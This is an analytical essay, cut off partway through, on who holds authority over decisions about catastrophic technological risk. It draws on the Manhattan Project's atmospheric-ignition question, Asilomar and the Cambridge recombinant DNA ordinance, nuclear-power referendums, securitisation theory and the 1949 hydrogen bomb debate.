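# Who decides on catastrophic technological risk: political, security and technocratic processes, and what they imply for advanced AI

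## What a decision about catastrophic risk consists of, and three ways of making it

A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm on the scale of very many deaths or the collapse of societies. An existential risk is a chance of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A few technologies, most plainly nuclear weapons, carry risks of this size, and somebody has to decide whether to build, test or release them, or to stop. Decision authority is the recognised power to define such a risk, assess it, accept it, forbid it or stop it. Societies have given that authority to voters and legislatures, to leaders acting in an emergency, and to experts and regulators. Governments and companies now disagree about who should have it for advanced artificial intelligence.

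Physicists in the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs, faced such a decision before any bomb existed.

### The fear that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists under Robert Oppenheimer and Edward Teller was studying whether a fission explosion, which splits heavy nuclei, could set off a much larger fusion explosion in heavy hydrogen. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) recounts that Teller noticed either kind of bomb would produce temperatures never before reached on Earth. At those temperatures, nuclei in the surrounding air or water might fuse and release enough energy to make their neighbours fuse too. A single test might then start a reaction that spread around the world and ended human life.

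Oppenheimer thought this serious enough to take in person to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, who later headed the project's theoretical division, stayed behind and worked on the problem. In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe said that the fusion of two nitrogen nuclei was "incredibly unlikely", that Teller soon agreed, and that Oppenheimer was persuaded when he returned from seeing Compton. (Accounts differ slightly on the dates, and Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* puts the visit to Compton in July 1943.) Teller later gave the question to Emil Konopinski at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory. Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote a report that circulated inside the laboratory and stayed classified until 1973.

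Air keeps burning only if each newly heated region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it, so the three physicists compared the two rates. Hot electrons lose energy as radiation, which escapes because air is transparent to it. The physicists deliberately chose assumptions that made ignition more likely, for instance that nitrogen nuclei fuse far more readily than anyone expected. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature, though only by a factor of about 1.6 at the very hottest, and no bomb then in prospect could heat a large enough volume of air to that point. The public version of the report dates from August 1946, thirteen months after the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of 16 July 1945. Its ending is less confident than Bethe's recollections, describing the argument as complex and lacking a good experimental basis, and more work as highly desirable.

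Teller raised the danger, and he, Bethe, Konopinski and Marvin did the calculations. In the Nautilus account, Compton and Oppenheimer judged that the work should go on, because they feared a German bomb and saw no option but to continue while they tried to measure the risk.

Nobody outside the project took part in any of this. Wartime secrecy ruled out external review, and Ord observes that an ordinary academic paper gets more outside scrutiny. Neither he nor Bethe describes the warning going any higher than Compton. Legislators heard about the question after the bomb had been built, when, according to Time magazine, Bethe told the Senate's Atomic Energy Committee that ignition of the air or sea seemed extremely unlikely. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner turned critic, complained in an interview with The Real News Network that no scientist had come forward to warn of the danger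 to life on Earth. In Germany, a version of the question did reach the head of government. The armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a fission reaction could continue without limit, got no final answer, and discussed the matter with Hitler, who was not pleased by the idea. Germany failed to build a bomb for a different reason. According to Nautilus, its physicists doubted they could deliver one in time to affect the war.

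### Did anyone apply a threshold of three in a million?

Compton described his standard differently on different occasions. In one version, which CounterPunch's opinion piece *Trinity Bomb Test* (2025) quotes from Ord's book *The Precipice*, the bombs must never be made unless the physicists could reach a firm conclusion that the bombs would not explode the air or the sea. This is close to requiring proof that such an explosion is impossible, and it includes no numerical threshold.

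The number appeared in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in a Sunday newspaper supplement. According to Nautilus, Compton told her that he would let the project proceed only if the calculated chance of destroying the world was below three in a million, and the estimate was lower than that. Horgan reports the same interview as giving odds slightly below one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Bethe wrote in the 1970s that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" because it was impossible. Nautilus also questions the interview itself, since many of its quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word.

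The threshold was probably never used as a decision rule. The only evidence for it is a magazine article published fourteen years after the test. The physicists' method also could not have produced a probability to compare with the threshold, because comparing energy gained with energy lost shows whether air can burn, not how likely it is to burn. And if Bethe's memory is right, Compton never saw the calculations. He might still have had a rough number in mind, or heard one in conversation, but nothing suggests that anyone calculated a probability and checked it against a limit.

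Bethe's reply doesn't address the chance that the calculation was wrong. Ord illustrates this risk with the Castle Bravo test of 1954. The Los Alamos scientists expected the thermonuclear bomb to yield 5 megatons because they assumed that lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in its fuel, would contribute nothing. It contributed more than the other form did, and the explosion was three times as powerful as predicted. Scientists at the same laboratory made this error despite having more time and a better knowledge of fusion than they had in 1945. Ord thinks we should have demanded less than a 1 per cent chance of a major error in the ignition calculation, and he is not sure the project met even that standard.

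The comparison is a little unfair to Konopinski and his colleagues, who made pessimistic assumptions where the Bravo team did not. But Bravo went wrong because its designers left out a reaction, and pessimism about the reactions considered does not protect against such an omission. The 1946 report leaves open the distant possibility of some other kind of burning. A calculation published in 1979 supported Bethe's conclusion, finding that neither the air nor the oceans can sustain such a detonation. The decision turned out well, but the question that bears on how to make such decisions is whether the people who made it had good enough grounds in July 1945.

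### Six powers inside one decision

"Who decided?" has no single answer in this case, because the decision had at least six parts.

Someone had to define the problem. Teller framed it as a physics question, whether nitrogen in the air could sustain a fusion reaction, which made physicists the people competent to answer it. Other scientists feared that the bomb would lead to an arms race that could threaten civilisation, and that question went to political leaders. Niels Bohr took President Roosevelt a plan to bring in the Soviet Union as a partner, but Winston Churchill blocked it.

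Bethe and then Konopinski's group estimated the risk. If anyone set the tolerable level, it was Compton. In his memoir he treats the standard as his to set, though no one seems to have given him that task. Setting a tolerable level is a different kind of task from estimating a risk. A physicist can show that losses exceed gains by a factor of 1.6, but cannot use physics to decide whether that margin is enough when everyone's life depends on it.

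Compton and Oppenheimer gave the approval on the ignition danger. Roosevelt's government had committed to the programme as a whole, and there is no sign that it knew of the ignition question when it did so. Compton wrote as though he had the power to stop the programme, but he never had to try. At its peak the programme employed a thousandth of the American population, and it is hard to believe that one physicist could have shut it down with an argument his colleagues thought mistaken. Stopping it would also not have stopped the German project, which could have caused the same disaster if Teller's hypothesis was right.

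The last power, reviewing the decision afterwards, was spread across several people, most of them insiders. Bethe made the case for safety to the public in an essay of the 1940s, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* later republished as Bethe (2020). He argued that nuclear reactions would be rarer in the material around a bomb than inside a star, and that even in a star the carbon would take millions of years to burn. In 1975 the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley reopened the question in the same journal. Batzel (1975) replied within weeks in *LLL Comments on "The Ultimate Catastrophe"*, a letter from the Livermore weapons laboratory to an official in charge of military applications at the government's energy research agency. The reassurance was sound, but a sceptical outsider had little reason to trust it, because it came from one part of the weapons establishment and was addressed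 to another.

These powers can sit with one person or with many. *Who shapes global risk?* (FJehn, 2026) notes that the American president has sole authority to approve a nuclear strike and does not need the consent of the four key advisers. A small group can also share a power equally. Ord describes Leo Szilard, Teller and Enrico Fermi meeting in New York in March 1939 and settling a question about their own research by a vote. When people argue that "experts" or "the public" should decide about a dangerous technology, it helps to ask which of the six powers they mean. Few would want the public to vote on a calculation of nuclear reaction rates, but it does not follow that the people who can do the calculation should also choose the margin.

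### Why catastrophic risk strains ordinary decision-making

Much of ordinary safety practice grows out of accidents. The Castle Bravo test irradiated a far larger area than planned and caused an international incident, but American designers learned from it and made lithium-7 a standard ingredient of their later bombs. If a test had ignited the atmosphere, nobody would have survived to learn from it. People also learn little from success in such cases. The harmless outcome at Trinity was to be expected whether the risk was zero or three in a million. Governments are poorly placed to act until a disaster has happened. FJehn cites a study in which Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 civil servants, campaigners and people from business about global catastrophic risk, and a recurring complaint was that government mostly reacts.

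Without a record of failures, people who disagree about a probability have no agreed way to settle it, and they may not even agree on what caution requires. When Szilard tried in 1939 to persuade Fermi to keep the idea of a nuclear chain reaction secret, both men claimed to be the conservative one. Fermi meant that a scientist should play down a dramatic and unproven possibility, while Szilard meant that one should assume it was real and take precautions. Ord adds that the Manhattan Project's physicists had a motive to find the bomb safe, since it would greatly benefit their country. He suggests that, even under secrecy, the project could have had a "red team" told to build the strongest case against going ahead and a second group working through the physics independently. These checks would have given more people a chance to catch an error, though they would not have produced a true probability.

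The danger also falls on people who never chose it. Compton told Buck that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". He may well have been right, but he was weighing that choice for people in every country, including neutral ones, and for everyone who might be born later. Ord doubts that one nation, let alone a handful of scientists, should have decided whether the safety check was adequate. FJehn argues more broadly that a small number of powerful institutions create most human-made catastrophic risk, while nearly everyone else is merely exposed to it. Two countries hold almost 90 per cent of the world's nuclear weapons. Some of FJehn's post is polemical, such as the suggestion that the United States military could count as the largest single contributor to global risk, but the point about concentration does not depend on that.

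Finally, rivals may go ahead anyway. Szilard asked Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in France to keep quiet about chain reactions in 1939. The team published in March and April, and by the end of April German officials had held a secret meeting on fission. Ord connects such episodes with the "unilateralist's curse". Suppose several parties can each take a risky step alone, and each estimates whether the benefits outweigh the harm. The step happens as soon as one of them thinks it worthwhile, so the most optimistic party decides for everybody, even if all the others are against it. Nick Bostrom and colleagues, who described the problem, propose that the parties pool their estimates and act on the median, or vote. Three friends in New York could do that, but countries at war could not. Even if they could, fear of a rival would change their estimates, because holding back would no longer guarantee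 safety. Racing can also speed up the rival. Ord judges that signs of the American work slightly accelerated the German programme it was meant to beat.

Ordinary regulation meets all four difficulties in milder forms. Catastrophic risk brings them together, and at a scale where a mistake may be final.

### Three processes

Societies have three main ways of reaching such decisions. In a politicised process, people decide through open public contest, weighing the risk against other things they want. "Politicised" here does not mean "partisan". In a securitised process, leaders and security institutions decide after winning acceptance for emergency measures against a threat to survival. In a technocratic process, experts or regulators estimate the risk and compare it with a standard.

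The table extends a comparison that *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) adapted from Rhinard and colleagues (2024). The comparison covers how each approach describes a danger, the aim it sets and the measures it justifies. The columns on who acts and how anyone can object are additions that follow from the definitions just given.

| Process | Typical claim | Who decides | Kind of measure | How others can challenge it |
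|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politicised | The technology is governable, and its risk is one consideration among several | Voters, legislatures, courts, citizen bodies | Laws and compromises that trade safety against other goods | Elections, repeal, lawsuits, public campaigns |
| Securitised | Something we value faces a threat to its survival | Leaders and security institutions | Exceptional measures, such as secrecy and action free of the usual constraints | Refusing to accept the claim; inquiries, often long after the event |
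| Technocratic | Certain conditions could lead to harm, and experts can estimate how likely and how severe | Experts and regulators | Standards, safety margins, permits that depend on an estimate | Disputing the data, the method or the standard; independent review; appeal |

The third row departs from the original, in which Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells place a middle category, risk-based securitisation, between politicisation and threat-based securitisation. Risk-based securitisation describes a danger as a set of conditions that could lead to harm, aims at better governance and resilience, and justifies precautions such as safety margins. Much technocratic management looks just like this, but the two differ. Risk-based securitisation is a way of presenting a danger, and a president or a newspaper can use it without estimating anything. Whether a process is technocratic depends on who decides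 and by what test. A regulator who licenses a plant because its estimated risk falls below the legal limit is acting technocratically, even where a precautionary argument would call for a further margin.

Actual decisions mix the rows, as the ignition case did. Fear of a German bomb had put the whole project under emergency secrecy, which is characteristic of a securitised process. A few physicists within the project handled the danger much as a technical regulator might, by calculation and with pessimistic assumptions. But much of the reliability of expert judgement comes from outsiders who are free to criticise it, and the secrecy had shut them out.

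## Politicised decisions, where the public and its representatives choose

A politicised process requires open contest, the freedom to trade a risk against other goods, and a government that answers for the outcome. The physicists who checked whether a bomb could ignite the air answered to nobody outside their own project, so their process was not politicised. A public inquiry that ministers are free to ignore allows open contest, but no government answers for its findings. A regulator who must refuse every plant above a fixed risk limit cannot weigh the risk against the jobs that depend on the plant.

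In everyday use, "politicised" means polarised along party lines. That kind of polarisation can disrupt the work of a regulator or a general as easily as a parliament's, and open politics does not always produce it. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, argued furiously about genetic research in 1976 and then passed its rules by nine votes to none.

Those who take part in such a process can hold different shares of the six powers over a risk.

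| Actor | Powers it can hold | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | Setting the tolerable level, approving, stopping | They usually answer yes or no to a question someone else wrote |
| Legislatures | All six, though they normally leave the estimate to experts | Their laws stop at the border |
| Local councils | Defining, setting the tolerable level, approving and stopping, within their area | Higher law may override them |
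| Courts | Reviewing, stopping | They wait for someone to sue, and often rule only on who had authority |
| Campaigners | Defining, and estimating if scientists join them | They cannot approve or forbid anything |
| Press | Defining, reviewing | Its influence depends on someone in office reacting |
| Citizen panels | Estimating, and recommending a tolerable level | An elected body has to adopt the advice |

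Campaigners depend heavily on their scientific allies. According to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* (2019), American groups that opposed new nuclear plants around 1970 had not found a respectable technical basis for their fear of an accident. The Union of Concerned Scientists could help supply one. It brought in a young economist to organise its part in the hearings on the Pilgrim reactor, and filed its petition hours before the deadline.

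### Asilomar, and who was not there

Recombinant DNA research joins genetic material from different organisms. In the early 1970s nobody knew whether the resulting microbes could make people ill. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, describes a tense telephone call in June 1971, when the biologist Bob Pollack challenged Paul Berg of Stanford over his plan to put DNA from SV40, a virus that some feared might cause cancer in humans, into the common gut bacterium *E. coli*. Berg dismissed the worry at first, but after talking to colleagues he dropped the experiment a few months later. In the summer of 1971, about eighty people at a scientific school in Sicily argued over genetic engineering until midnight. Many wanted to discuss ethics and the control of human behaviour, while Berg would have preferred to discuss health hazards. The official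 bodies that later took up the question mostly kept to health hazards.

In July 1974 Berg and several colleagues published a letter asking scientists to refrain voluntarily from two kinds of experiment. As *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* explains, one kind gave bacteria a type of drug resistance that their species did not already have. The other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria carry. The letter also called for a meeting, which took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975.

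*Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting* (Dworkin, 1978) is an eyewitness account by one of the four lawyers invited. Dworkin counts 134 scientists besides the six organisers, 52 of them from outside the United States, and 16 journalists. Everyone knew that the purpose was to decide whether to lift the moratorium and on what terms, yet the programme set aside only part of one afternoon and one evening for policy. When someone raised a policy question at another session, the others ignored it or the chair ruled it out of order. Speakers did say repeatedly that avoiding outside control was crucial. Dworkin's remark that a court might hold them liable if their work injured someone shook the participants most, though the point was elementary to any lawyer.

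At half past eight on the last morning, the organisers handed out a statement of about 2,500 words for adoption by noon. Participants voted on each provision, with amendments read out too fast to write down. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, complained of being "railroaded". The meeting overwhelmingly adopted the statement, which ended the moratorium and set safeguards for the experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, based its June 1976 guidelines largely on the meeting's work.

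Asilomar was a technocratic process in the terms used here, although all the voting made it look democratic. The voters were molecular biologists, who defined the danger, estimated it and chose the tolerable level themselves. Dworkin compares the conference to an early New England town meeting, where the leading men proposed and the town ratified.

The most vocal scientific critics had refused to come, and nobody represented the people who lived near the laboratories. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent an open letter demanding public participation. Dworkin thinks the boycott made tactical sense, because critics who attended would have lent moral weight to a statement they could not block. Cobb notes some less expected absences. Niels Jerne, an immunologist invited to join the organising committee, took no part, for reasons that remain unclear. Matthew Meselson,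 a Harvard biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, was also missing, and Cobb thinks he would have deepened the discussion of deliberate misuse.

The organisers had held back their own work and invited both the press and their opponents, so it would be unfair to treat them as merely self-serving. Still, admirers have attached great importance to the meeting. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that its legacy is the model of scientific self-regulation rather than its specific rules. In an editorial summarised in the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025), the policy scholar Shobita Parthasarathy suggests that the conference may have made it harder for scientists to consider public concerns around the world. The organisers of a successor meeting in 2025 seem to have responded to some of this criticism. Making Science Public's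 *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) lists government and company representatives, ethicists, artists and indigenous organisations among those present.

### Cambridge takes up the question

The NIH guidelines ranked laboratories by physical containment, from P1, the least strict, to P4. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in one of the most densely populated cities in the country. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) reconstructs how the plan became public. In February 1976 Harvard used a local paper's classified advertisements to announce a meeting about the building work, without mentioning recombinant DNA, and few people came. Some of Harvard's biologists objected. Scientists worried about safety invited a city councillor, Barbara Ackermann, to watch an internal review, and on 8 June the *Boston Phoenix* ran a cover story on "Biohazards at Harvard". A secretary showed it to the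 mayor, Alfred Vellucci.

Vellucci had built a career on baiting Harvard, and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. He enjoyed the hearings, which began on 23 June, the day the NIH released its guidelines. A 2026 anniversary article in Cambridge Day quotes him warning that something like "a Frankenstein" might crawl out of the laboratory. But he also asked whether such work would be safer in an isolated place than in a crowded city, a question that had not been raised at Asilomar. He talked about sewers and about dead fish in the Charles River. Scheffler argues that this changed the definition of the problem from a risk for scientists to manage inside the laboratory, as it had been at Asilomar, to a matter of municipal public health, over which Massachusetts cities had long held broad powers.

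In July the council voted five to four for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on work needing P3 or P4 containment, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. Scheffler says the ban covered all recombinant DNA work, but the narrower version fits the question the city then asked its review board. The council later extended the moratorium by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*.

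The council also wanted a review board, and left its make-up to the city manager, James Sullivan. He chose nine residents. The health commissioner took the chair, and the others were a doctor certified in infectious diseases, a public health nurse, a structural engineer, a Catholic sister who was secretary to a hospital's board, a businessman who had been mayor, a former councillor, a member of a neighbourhood committee, and Sheldon Krimsky, a policy academic at Tufts University. In his letter of 6 August, Sullivan (1976) explained that he had rejected a board of supporters, opponents and neutrals because it would have spent its time fighting over the neutrals. He also rejected a board of geneticists, who he thought would bring preconceived views, since the city faced the question only because scientists disagreed.

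None of them did biological research, but the group had too much medical and engineering experience for "lay" to be an accurate description. They were not all neutral either, as Scheffler describes Krimsky as aligned with Science for the People.

### What the review board heard and what the city enacted

Sullivan asked the board whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. The board could hire consultants, ask for laboratory plans, and request reports from the biohazard committees at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Its tasks included reviewing the NIH guidelines, how laboratories' compliance was checked, and the procedures for accidents such as fires. According to Cambridge Day, which counts seven members rather than nine, the board met twice a week for four months and heard both sides as a jury would.

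Members held that researchers should prove the work safe for the city "beyond all reasonable doubt". Taken literally, this standard would have ruled out any experiment with unknown hazards, but the board seems to have used it as a reason for extra safeguards. In its unanimous report of December 1976, the board let P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with additions. It set aside the "philosophical issues" as outside its remit, so once again no official body took up the ethical questions raised in Sicily. The board did insist that the weighing of risks against benefits should not be confined to the scientific establishment.

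The council voted on 7 February 1977. Vellucci first tried to ban the research altogether and lost. Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*, reports that Vellucci then joined the unanimous vote for the board's proposals but filed an affidavit recording his opposition.

The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines compulsory for everyone in the city. Until then, they had bound only researchers with federal money. The ordinance required P3 experiments to use a host organism of at least grade EK2, one so weakened that it was unlikely to survive outside the laboratory, and banned anything more hazardous. Laboratories had to test new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics and try to detect whether any had escaped into their workers' guts. Each institution's safety committee needed an outside member approved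 by the city. A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee would oversee the system, and violators faced a fine of 200 dollars a day and possible closure. If the NIH later lowered the containment level for an experiment, Cambridge laboratories needed the city's committee to agree before they could do the same.

The restrictions hampered scientists at once. David Baltimore, an MIT virologist who had helped organise Asilomar, complained to his university that the city forbade work that the NIH allowed. "We need to be cloning now," he wrote. Harvard biologists had to borrow bench space at MIT, on Long Island or further away while they waited for their own laboratory.

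By 1979 the oversight committee had lost too many members to function, and a 1978 ordinance had accidentally repealed the recombinant DNA rules. The mistake came to light when Biogen, a biotechnology company, wrote to the city in 1980 about opening a laboratory. Scheffler found that Biogen preferred Cambridge partly because the argument there was over, whereas nobody could predict what neighbouring towns would do. Another firm, the Genetics Institute, met 200 sceptical residents in nearby Somerville and gave up on the site. Biogen helped to revise the Cambridge ordinance, accepting inspections and fees but resisting a full permit review every year. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, conclude that the strict rules anchored the industry in the city. Vellucci also came round, and in 1982 he privately told the head of the Genetics Institute that he would "roast" him at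 the public hearing but wanted the firm's jobs and taxes. A politicised process can trade a risk against other goods in this way, though not always admirably.

### Votes on nuclear power

Austria put a similar decision to its whole electorate. By the end of the 1960s, its government had committed itself to a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, on the Danube. Broadcasts in the Österreichische Mediathek, a national sound archive, covered Austria's nuclear plans only sporadically until 1976, then steadily more. Citizens' groups formed, demonstrations grew, and the government announced a referendum. According to the conservation group Naturschutzbund, ministers took a clear Yes for granted. The ballot paper asked whether parliament's decision of 28 June 1978 on the peaceful use of nuclear energy, which would put Zwentendorf into operation, should become law (wording reproduced in Zeinhofer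 2020, *Volksabstimmungen*).

On the evening of 5 November 1978 the interior minister announced that voters had narrowly rejected the finished plant, which never operated. Zwentendorf's *The year 1978* records 1,606,308 votes against (50.47 per cent) and 1,576,839 for (49.53 per cent), a margin of 29,469. Wikipedia's *1978 Austrian nuclear power referendum* puts the margin at 30,068 and the turnout at 64 per cent.

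The result is hard to interpret as a judgement about risk, because Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents a reason to vote No whatever they thought of reactors. The margin was under one percentage point, so a modest number of such votes would have been enough to change the outcome.

Switzerland offers better evidence on whether voters understood the question. In February 1979 a popular initiative to restrict nuclear power failed by 48.8 to 51.2 per cent. In a survey taken just afterwards, summarised by Swissvotes, about 15 per cent of No voters believed they had voted against building nuclear plants, when they had voted against the restriction. If that share held across all 965,927 No votes, about 145,000 people voted for the opposite of what they wanted, more than three times the winning margin. Some Yes voters may have made the reverse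 mistake, and the initiative also needed a majority of cantons, which it missed by 9 to 14. But the popular majority may well have rested on a misreading. Three months later the Swiss approved, by 68.9 per cent, a milder change that Swissvotes describes as giving politicians a say in reactor licensing for the first time.

Italy voted in June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident in Japan. About 94 per cent of voters chose to repeal the law that would have allowed new reactors, on a turnout of about 55 per cent. Austrians had split almost evenly in their earlier vote on a plant that had never run. It is disputed whether the Italians learned from a disaster or overreacted to one, as part of a wider disagreement about how the public perceives risk. Either way, the two results suggest that recent news partly determines how people vote in a referendum.

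### How well lay bodies judged the evidence

The Cambridge board has the strongest record of these cases. George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, both told the Harvard Crimson that the panel had impressed them. Wald's praise counts for more because he had wanted a different outcome. The board's recommendations were also specific enough to act on, though it took several of them from other groups' reports.

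One reason for caution is that, according to Cambridge Day, the supporters of the research had the more polished case, and a jury can mistake a polished case for a correct one. The article also notes that no public health crisis has ever followed from this kind of research. That supports the decision to let it continue, but doesn't show whether the city's additional rules were necessary, since the NIH guidelines alone might have been enough.

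The evidence on other panels is thinner, and much of it comes from people who favour them. In Denmark a public board runs "consensus conferences", a forerunner of the citizens' assemblies that some people now propose for AI. As the Context Institute describes them, a lay panel reads about the topic and writes its own questions. The board then recruits experts with widely differing views to answer them in plain language at a three-day public meeting. Organisers in the United States tried something similar on telecommunications. All 15 members attended every session, and according to an account published by IIED, an environment and development institute, their questions were sometimes more technical than the experts' testimony. The writer of that account helped to promote the panel, and telecommunications policy does not threaten many lives, so at most this shows that ordinary people will do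 the work if given time.

Members of the Cambridge board spent four months on one question and could request more information, while a voter in a referendum has little reason to spend that long. I expect a panel to catch a flaw in a safety case far more often than an electorate would, and nothing in these cases suggests otherwise. But a referendum can show whether the people who bear a risk accept it, which a panel of nine cannot. That matters to anyone who thinks consent is what makes imposing a risk legitimate.

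These decisions were slow. Cambridge passed its ordinance eight months after the newspaper story and two and a half years after Berg's letter. The city could take that long because scientists had agreed to wait. Austria voted about a decade after the decision to build, when the money had been spent and the plant was ready.

### When the risk crosses a border

While the city debated, Daniel Branton, the chair of Harvard's biohazards committee, asked why people were talking only about Cambridge. People came to Harvard from all over, he said, and if an organism escaped "we might as well be talking about the world". He meant to calm residents, but his remark also shows the weakness of local control. Keeping a laboratory out of a city protects residents from a leaking drain but does little to protect them from an organism that spreads from person to person, because the same experiment in another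 town exposes them almost as much.

Work did move out of Cambridge, another case of the unilateralist's curse, this time with towns as the parties. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist who feared delay under the Cambridge rules, carried out important gene-cloning experiments at Porton Down, the British biological warfare laboratory. Ackermann, who steered the ordinance through the council, recognised the problem. She told colleagues that scientists who couldn't work in their laboratories would "do it in their basements in Belmont", a nearby suburb.

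Congress considered regulating recombinant DNA research but passed no law, so private companies stayed outside the federal rules. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts that a House subcommittee held hearings on the research on twelve days between March and September 1977, and that James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, campaigned against any legislation. Without a national law, towns adopted their own rules one by one. By 2024 ninety communities in the Boston area had regulations, many modelled on those of Cambridge. In the 1980s the state's highest court ruled, in a case about toxic chemicals, that federal law did not override stricter local health rules. Under the city code in the Cambridge Public Health Department's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022), the NIH guidelines stay in force locally even if the NIH abolishes them.

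Local rules can spread by imitation, but in this case it took decades and required an industry that wanted to be in Boston. Asilomar had a far wider reach than a city because its participants came from many countries, but Dworkin points out that its statement had no legal standing abroad and was only advice to an agency at home.

Votes on nuclear power similarly excluded people across the border. Austria's referendum could stop the Zwentendorf plant but not a reactor in a neighbouring country. Some of the earliest and most intense Austrian opposition came from Vorarlberg, the westernmost province, where people were also fighting a proposed Swiss plant near the border. They could not vote in Switzerland's February 1979 referendum on nuclear power.

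## Securitised decisions, where leaders claim emergency authority

Austria and Switzerland were on good terms and could negotiate about a reactor near their border. But when the danger is a hostile state's weapon, a few officials have usually decided in secret how to respond, and voters have found out later. International relations scholars have a theory of how leaders gain this kind of authority, a process they call securitisation.

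### How a danger becomes an emergency

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, of the Copenhagen School, set out the theory of securitisation in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They place public issues on a scale from non-politicised through politicised to securitised. The state does not deal with non-politicised issues, and there is little public debate about them. Politicised issues are part of public policy and require a government decision. Securitised issues are handled outside normal political procedure.

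Securitisation begins when a securitising actor, usually somebody in authority, claims that a threat endangers the survival of a referent object, such as a state, and that this justifies extraordinary measures. This claim is a securitising move, and it becomes a securitisation only when an audience accepts it. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* compares such claims to betting or naming a ship, where saying the words performs the act. Betting is the closer comparison, because a bet also needs someone to accept it.

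The theory covers how an audience comes to accept something as a threat, and leaves open whether the threat is real. Leaders can persuade an audience of a danger that does not exist or fail to persuade it of a real one. Saying that American officials "securitised" the Soviet bomb is therefore not a criticism of them, since the bomb existed.

The Copenhagen School lists three conditions that help a securitising move succeed. The claim has to take a recognisable form, with a threat to survival, a point of no return and a way out. The speaker needs standing with the audience. It also helps if people already associate the supposed threat with danger, as they do with tanks massing at a border. Stritzel (2007) finds tensions within this scheme and considers parts of it too vague.

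The audience is the hardest part to identify. Paul Roe, who studied Britain's decision to invade Iraq, distinguished the public, which can give a leader moral support, from a parliament, which can give or refuse formal consent. If the decision is secret, the public cannot accept or reject it, and the audience shrinks to people with security clearances. One could object that a claim heard only inside the government is ordinary bureaucratic argument, so the word "securitisation" adds nothing. The best reply is that the public may have already accepted the secrecy in general terms, and that officials then rely on that acceptance for years.

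A second group of scholars, the Paris School associated with Didier Bigo, argues that officials also build up security authority through routine administration, such as classification rules, databases, surveillance and budgets, without dramatic speeches or broken laws. Floyd, in *Extraordinary or ordinary measures*, reports a related criticism of the Copenhagen theory, that liberal democracies often respond to threats without exceptional policies. She describes the Copenhagen idea of an exception as "executive unilateralism", meaning the executive decides both whether there is an emergency and what to do about it. The American decision to build the hydrogen bomb has elements of both accounts.

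### The advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* lists events that had already alarmed Washington in the previous eighteen months: a coup that installed a government subservient to Moscow, the Soviet blockade of Berlin and the Communist capture of Peking. Some scientists and officials wanted to respond by developing the "Super", the fusion bomb that Teller had been studying in 1942 when he raised the alarm about the atmosphere. The bomb's fuel would be deuterium, or heavy hydrogen.

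The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers whether it should develop the Super, or hydrogen bomb, as fast as possible. The advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, met on 29 and 30 October 1949 and questioned the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, other officers, intelligence staff and a senior diplomat. Eight of the nine advisers attended, and none would endorse a crash programme.

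The General Advisory Committee (1949) estimated that an imaginative and concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. But theory could not settle whether a design would work, so it would have to be built and tested. Once ignition worked, adding cheap deuterium would make the explosion larger, and the only limit would be how large a bomb could be delivered. A ship could carry a larger one than an aircraft. The committee expected a bomb some hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones, able to devastate hundreds of square miles.

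Six members, including Oppenheimer and the Harvard president James Conant, wrote that such a bomb should never be produced. Using it would mean deciding to kill a vast number of civilians, and they feared that the radioactivity from a few explosions might have global effects. They also argued on military grounds that American work on the Super would not deter the Soviet Union from building one, and that if the Soviets ever used it, the United States could retaliate to comparable effect with its large stock of atomic bombs. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but made their opposition conditional on what other countries did. They wanted the United States to invite all nations to pledge not to develop it, and thought that existing instruments would very probably detect a test by any country that cheated.

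The same report also called for more fissile material and for atomic bombs suited to the battlefield, so none of this came from opponents of nuclear weapons.

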